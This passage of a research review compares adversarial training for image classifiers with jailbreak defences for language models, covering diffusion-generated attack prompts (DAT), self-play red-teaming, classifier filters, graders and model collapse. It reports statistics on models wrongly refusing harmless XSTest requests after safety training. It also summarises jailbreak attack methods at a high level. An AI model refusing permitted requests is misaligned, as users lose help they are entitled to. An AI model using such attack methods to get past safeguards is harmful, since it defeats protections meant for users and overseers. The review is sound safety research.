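When Llama3-8B trained on embedding attacks alone, at least one attack succeeded on 88% of the requests. Training with DAT, which combines embedding attacks with generated prompts, lowered this to 36%. When the model trained on generated prompts alone, it resisted most diffusion-generated attacks, but random changes to the text still succeeded on 88% of the requests.

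Nearly all of DAT's advantage comes from one attack, which uses the same technique that produced the training prompts, though on different requests. On the other attacks, DAT and the earlier methods score close together, and with 100 requests a gap of a few points means little. The main test also did not include translated or past-tense requests, the failures that motivated the work. It is therefore unclear how far DAT's broader coverage extends beyond prompts from diffusion models.

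DAT also makes models refuse more harmless requests. The XSTest score of Llama3-8B fell from 66.0% to 46.4%, the same score as with embedding attacks alone. For Qwen2.5-14B, it fell from 74.8% to 46.4%, eight points lower than with embedding attacks alone. When Hu and colleagues weakened the training, the Llama model stayed almost as helpful as the original but was only about as robust as models trained with earlier methods.

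Two further experiments on Llama3-8B support the claim that the prompts themselves matter. In the first, the success rate of diffusion-generated attacks fell from 54% to 22% as the number of generated prompts per behaviour rose from 1 to 16, while the XSTest score stayed near 40%. The second compared the 16 most effective prompts with the 16 least effective. At equal helpfulness, the model resisted 78% of the attacks after training on the best prompts and 39% after training on the worst. Training on a single good prompt per behaviour gave 46%, which was still higher than training on the 16 worst.

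The paper also has a theorem with the same role as the Wasserstein bound of Sehwag and colleagues. If the loss always lies between −M and M, then

$$|R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{diff}}|\le 2M\varepsilon.$$

R_pop is the average loss under attack on real prompts that lead to harmful answers, and R_diff is the same average on generated prompts. Here ε is the average total variation distance between the distributions of real and generated prompts, not a perturbation budget. The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

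The difference can never exceed 2M even without the theorem, so the theorem is informative only when ε is well below 1. The team did not estimate ε, and it could easily be close to 1 for whole passages of text. The theorem also assumes that training uses everything the generator produces, whereas DAT keeps only the 1.6% of prompts that work best against one model.

Hu and colleagues cite the 2023 image experiments of Wang and colleagues as a precedent, and suggest that future work could follow those experiments more closely by letting a generator write prompts without starting from a fixed harmful answer.

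### Keeping generated attacks varied

Other groups have also found that generated attacks tend to resemble each other. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to write attacks from 1,000 different starting prompts. When only the attacker learned, its attacks drifted towards a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns, whatever the starting prompt. When one model played both attacker and defender and learned in both roles, the attacks stayed varied, presumably because repeating an attack stops working against a defender that keeps learning.

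*GPT-Red* (2026) applies self-play on a larger scale, training one attacker and a set of different defenders at the same time. Early experiments used a single defender, and adding more made the attacks more diverse. The training also made the defenders more robust on tests they had not trained on.

Attacks that alter a model's internal state can also be repetitive. According to *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment* (2026), they usually push the model towards a fixed harmful answer or use fixed pairs of harmful and harmless examples, so they produce much the same bad behaviour each time. The paper's method has no target answer and instead looks for changes to the internal state that shift the model's behaviour strongly and in different directions. Training against the resulting wider range of harmful outputs made the model more resistant to jailbreaks.

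The harmless requests in training data also need variety. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) uses WildJailbreak, a dataset whose prompts came from GPT-4 and whose answers came mostly from GPT-3.5. It contains plain harmful requests, disguised harmful requests, plain harmless requests, and harmless requests that look like jailbreaks. Without that last kind, a model could learn to refuse anything with an unusual format. *Qwen-Scope* measures coverage by the internal features that the examples activate in a model, and generates new examples to cover selected safety-related features.

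Varying the prompts does not fix the problem that Qi and colleagues found in the answers. DAT trains on one harmful answer and one refusal per prompt, although the model could continue in many other ways. *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026) points out that a model which always opens with a refusal looks perfectly safe in ordinary tests, even if it cannot stop once a harmful answer has begun. The paper therefore uses adversarial training to teach the model to correct its own unsafe continuations. It tests this by replaying part of a harmful answer and sampling eight continuations from the model.

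## Does the lesson from images hold for language models?

The image experiments showed that a small training set leaves a classifier vulnerable to attack and that generated images can make up part of the shortage. A weaker version of this holds for language models. Training on more generated attacks, and more varied ones, usually makes a model or its filters harder to fool. But text has no perturbation budget or standard test, so researchers can't measure the gain as precisely as they can on CIFAR-10.

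### Few direct links to the image work

Little of the similarity comes from direct influence. Hu and colleagues cite the 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues on EDM images only in passing, and describe its generator as unconditional, although its best results came from a class-conditional one. They took their method of sampling prompts from earlier work on attacking language models. Sharma and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues both train their filters mainly on generated text, and cite none of the image papers from 2021 to 2023.

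The two fields overlap more in their researchers than in their citations. At least five people helped create both RobustBench and JailbreakBench, which supplied the harmful requests for Hu and colleagues' main test. One of them is Vikash Sehwag, the first author of the Princeton image paper.

### Coverage and the variety of prompts

The variety of generated prompts is a fairly close counterpart to coverage. Hu and colleagues used a network to score the similarity between pairs of prompts, where 1 means identical. Prompts from the diffusion model had an average similarity of 0.178, lower than the averages for two other attack methods. The diffusion model's prompts that worked on Llama3-8B also transferred to five other models more often, which suggests that they exploit weaknesses many models share.

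Gowal and colleagues could evaluate their generated images better, because they had test photographs to compare them with. The similarity score measures only how much the prompts differ from each other, not whether they resemble what attackers write. Prompts about unrelated topics would score as even more varied. A fixed test set would not fully solve this, because attackers change their prompts once a defence is in use.

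Image generators also produce ordinary pictures, which adversarial training then turns into attacks, whereas generated prompts are often attacks already, and researchers may keep only the ones that work. Sharma and colleagues advise checking that each generated attack gets a harmful answer from a model without safety training, because poor examples can make a filter worse. They offer this as practical experience, but it fits Hu and colleagues' finding that the most effective prompts made the best training data.

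Weak attacks can still be useful. *Forewarned is Forearmed* (2025) describes a method that generates jailbreak-like instructions to fill gaps in a model's safety training. These instructions succeeded less often than any of the established jailbreaks in the comparison, but training on them made models more resistant.

More varied training data does not by itself make a model safer. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) compares models fine-tuned on text written by people, by one language model or by several. For the larger model, Llama-70b, more diverse training data increased the risk of harmful answers. This was general training data rather than safety data, so the result does not contradict the case for training on varied attacks.

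### Labels and graders

For images, a labeller that was wrong on a quarter of the test photographs still preserved much of the gain in robustness. Researchers could measure the loss because people had reliably labelled the test photographs. With text, a language model often both selects the training data and grades the test. Hu and colleagues used the same grader, StrongREJECT, to choose their training prompts and to decide whether test attacks had succeeded. If the grader fails to flag some type of harmful answer, the training data will lack the prompts that lead to it, and the test won't count those answers as failures.

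*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem. A defence that filters answers with a model similar to the grader can score almost perfectly while failing wherever the grader fails. Comparing the grader's judgements with people's helps, but while anyone can check whether a picture shows a frog, only experts can tell whether technical instructions would work.

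### Needless refusals as the counterpart of clean accuracy

Training for robustness makes image classifiers less accurate on ordinary images and language models more likely to refuse harmless requests. General ability tests can miss these refusals. Hu and colleagues' training cut the share of harmless XSTest requests that Llama3-8B answered by almost 20 percentage points, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, went from 63.8% to 63.9%.

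Even XSTest scores can be misleading. Circuit Breakers, an earlier defence, scored 67.2%, slightly above the original model's 66.0%, but its training had included the XSTest questions.

On CIFAR-10, generated images often raised both clean and robust accuracy. In Hu and colleagues' work on language models, however, more generated prompts made the model more resistant to attack but left its XSTest score about the same. This is unsurprising, since additional harmful prompts do little to teach a model which harmless requests it should answer.

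Generated data that also covers acceptable requests can do better. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) reports adding up to 5,000 generated examples, whose prompts combine several intents, to a fixed set of safety data. The model's rate of harmless answers quickly passed 97% and stayed there, while its helpfulness kept improving until it won up to 73% of comparisons. This is the closest match to the image result, although the test measured general harmlessness rather than resistance to a determined attacker.

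How often a filter refuses harmless requests also depends on how many topics it has to block. Sharma and colleagues' improved filters raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points when they covered only chemical weapons. The same method with broader rules covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons wrongly blocked about 1.74%. A rate of needless refusals is therefore hard to interpret without the list of forbidden topics.

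### No counterpart to the perturbation budget

The budget ε exists because the right answer depends on the image. If an attacker could change a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, "dog" would be the correct label. A harmful answer is wrong whatever the prompt, so there is no natural limit on how far an attacker may reword the request. Rando and colleagues add that some researchers also let the attacker fine-tune the model or remove parts of it, which would make attacking an image classifier trivial.

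Without a limit on how much an attacker can change an input, there is no defined set of inputs over which to measure the worst case. Robust accuracy, certified robust accuracy and the estimated 90% ceiling on CIFAR-10 all depend on such a set. Researchers could define one artificially, for instance by letting attackers add only a prefix of fixed length, but Rando and colleagues note that the field has mostly preferred to study unrestricted attackers.

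Language models also have no agreed equivalent of AutoAttack. Hu and colleagues came close by counting a request as safe only if five attacks all failed, but their ranking of defences depends heavily on one of those attacks, which uses diffusion-generated prompts. The last column below leaves that attack out. It gives a range because the published figures don't show how often the other four attacks succeeded on the same requests.

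| Training of Llama3-8B | Any of five attacks succeeds | Any of the other four succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding attacks only | 88% | 13–17% |
| MixAT | 77% | 4–10% |
| DAT | 36% | 8–18% |

DAT is far ahead with all five attacks included, but without the diffusion attack, MixAT may well be the best of the three. By contrast, the last two attacks in AutoAttack made almost no difference on DeepMind's best image classifier.

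### Has the problem become too hard to measure?

Rando and colleagues argue that adversarial problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate with language models. For images, a program can follow the gradient to a strong attack, and adversarial training uses that attack at every step. Words cannot change by tiny amounts, and "harmful" has no exact formula, so automatic search works poorly and the best attacks often come from people. Because no program reliably finds the worst case, a defender cannot train against it. Evaluation is also harder because companies update their models without notice, so outside researchers cannot repeat old tests.

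They also note that the small-perturbation problem is still unsolved after a decade, even though it is much better defined. Salvatore and colleagues give a similar warning based on their work on images. They suspect that controlling a model's behaviour on all possible text may be even harder, because an enormous number of meaningless word sequences could produce any given output.

Rando and colleagues argue that the same dangerous knowledge can take many forms, including answers to a series of questions that each look harmless. They are replying to the objection that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than attacks on image classifiers, because a language model should never explain how to build a bomb, whereas a classifier must still recognise real cats.

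The best reply to Rando and colleagues' pessimism comes from Anthropic, where Rando and his co-author Nicholas Carlini work. People, whom Rando and colleagues consider the strongest attackers, have spent thousands of hours attacking its filters. Even so, Cunningham and colleagues' final system had only one serious failure and rarely refused ordinary requests.

These tests also suggest replacing ε, which limits the size of the change, with a limit on the attacker's effort. With the older filters, participants found four jailbreaks that worked on every test question, and estimated that they spent an average of 27 hours on each. With a single filter that read question and answer together, they found one, after 100 hours. These figures are rough because they depend on the attackers' skill, the reward and honest reporting.

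Partial protection may also help a lot when a harmful project has many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting one at all ten steps of a project would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, which is doubtful because a jailbreak that works on one question often works on others.

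Rando and colleagues accept that newer models are generally harder to attack, but think security in the worst case has barely improved. They also worry that outsiders cannot properly test defences that are layered and secret. Anthropic's results are good evidence of progress against people trying to get help with a few kinds of weapon. However, the results do not guarantee security in the worst case, and they come from the company that built the filters.

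### Do models degrade when they train on model output?

A common objection to training on generated data is model collapse, the gradual decline of generative models that train on the output of earlier ones. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two stages. A model first loses information about rare cases, and later its output becomes much less varied and bears little resemblance to the original data.

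Rare cases can disappear by chance. Suppose one prompt in a thousand is in Welsh. A sample of a thousand prompts then has about a 37% chance of containing no Welsh, since (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. A model trained only on that sample cannot generate Welsh prompts to train the next model. Each generation may lose other rare cases in the same way, and later generations cannot recover them.

Shumailov and colleagues tested this on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement dataset, fine-tuned the next copy on that dataset, and repeated the process. Later generations predicted real text less well and began to write passages that the first model would never have produced. When each generation was also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, performance fell only slightly.

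Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, questioned the assumption that new data replaces the old. They trained a series of small language models on children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous dataset, the error on test stories rose with every round. When the new stories joined the old ones, the error stayed level or fell. (The "real" stories had themselves come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.)

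Their analysis of linear models explains the difference. Each round adds noise, which has less effect when more other data dilutes it. The table gives the total error as a multiple of the first model's error.

| Training data in round n | Total error after n rounds |
|---|---|
| Only the latest model's output, same amount each time | 1 + 1 + 1 + … = n |
| Only the latest model's output, n times as much | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows like log n |
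| The original data and all output so far | at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65 |

More generated data therefore slows the decline, but in this model the decline stops only when the old data is kept. Keeping the old data helped less with variational autoencoders, a type of image generator, trained on photographs of faces. Their error still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces.

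Later work has clarified the dispute but not settled it. In *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of collapse in 28 papers. In one case, a generator's FID doubled over five rounds and then stopped rising. One team called this collapse because quality had fallen, while another said there was no collapse because the decline had stopped. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the most dramatic predictions rest on unrealistic assumptions, but that the loss of rare cases is a real danger. Rylan Schaeffer also co-wrote the 2024 reply, so the two papers are not independent.

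Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, proved that under standard statistical assumptions, models can avoid collapse even as the share of real data shrinks towards zero. They also proved that without some of those assumptions, collapse can be arbitrarily fast even when the original data stays in the training set. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites other work arguing that accumulating data only delays collapse, and that each round may need fresh real data. Reviews of the evidence in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) and *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) agree that real data stabilises training. The latter also recommends checking generated samples before using them.

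The safe share of generated data seems to depend on the model's size. *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training* (2025) covers language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on data that was up to 50% generated. The larger models could be trained on about twice the share of generated data as the smaller ones for the same loss of performance.

The image recipe avoids this feedback loop because the generator is trained once, on photographs, and never retrained on its own output. Most of the classifiers also train on real photographs, though Bartoldson and colleagues got good results without them. A single round of training on generated data can still lose rare cases, which may matter more for jailbreaks than for photographs because an attacker can look for them.

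Whether this training method causes collapse depends on how collapse is defined. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as a model performing significantly worse than it would if trained on the same amount of natural data. By that standard, the 2021 image classifiers had collapsed, since a million generated images helped less than half a million photographs did. They were still more robust than classifiers trained on the original photographs alone, which is the relevant comparison when no more photographs are available.

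Safety training for language models comes closer to a loop, because developers often train one model on another's answers. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) compares training Gemma 3 on its own fresh answers with training it on answers from its predecessor, Gemma 2. A few such steps are very different from many rounds without new data, but the risk grows if each model's safety data comes only from the previous model.

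### Do safety gains level off?

On CIFAR-10, the gains became small after about half a million generated images. There are signs of similar limits in safety training, but on much smaller datasets. In *Forewarned is Forearmed*, attack success kept falling over ten rounds of generation, but more slowly from the sixth round on, and each round took longer than the one before. Cunningham and colleagues' linear probe stopped improving after about a quarter of the available conversations, though such a simple classifier has little capacity to use more.

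In other experiments, the gains from more data had not reached a limit. Sharma and colleagues' filters, which are language models themselves, improved substantially with more training data. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025) reports that more training examples generally made models safer on topics and attack styles absent from training. Training on the full set lowered attack success rates by 10 to 30 percentage points.

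That paper also suggests why gains might level off early. There are only so many fundamentally different harmful requests, and the refusals that models learn from are nearly all alike. A generator can reword a request thousands of times without adding a new kind of harm or a better way to respond. Some methods also run short of useful examples as the model improves. The consistency-training experiment used only jailbreaks that worked on the model in question, which left 830 to 1,330 examples.

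Results can also plateau because the test is too easy. In the experiment with 5,000 generated examples, 97% of answers were harmless, which left little room for improvement even if a stronger attack would still expose many failures. Bartoldson and colleagues could separate the different limits for images because they tested hundreds of networks against one fixed attack. Nothing comparable exists for jailbreaks, so it is unclear which of these limits the safety experiments have reached.
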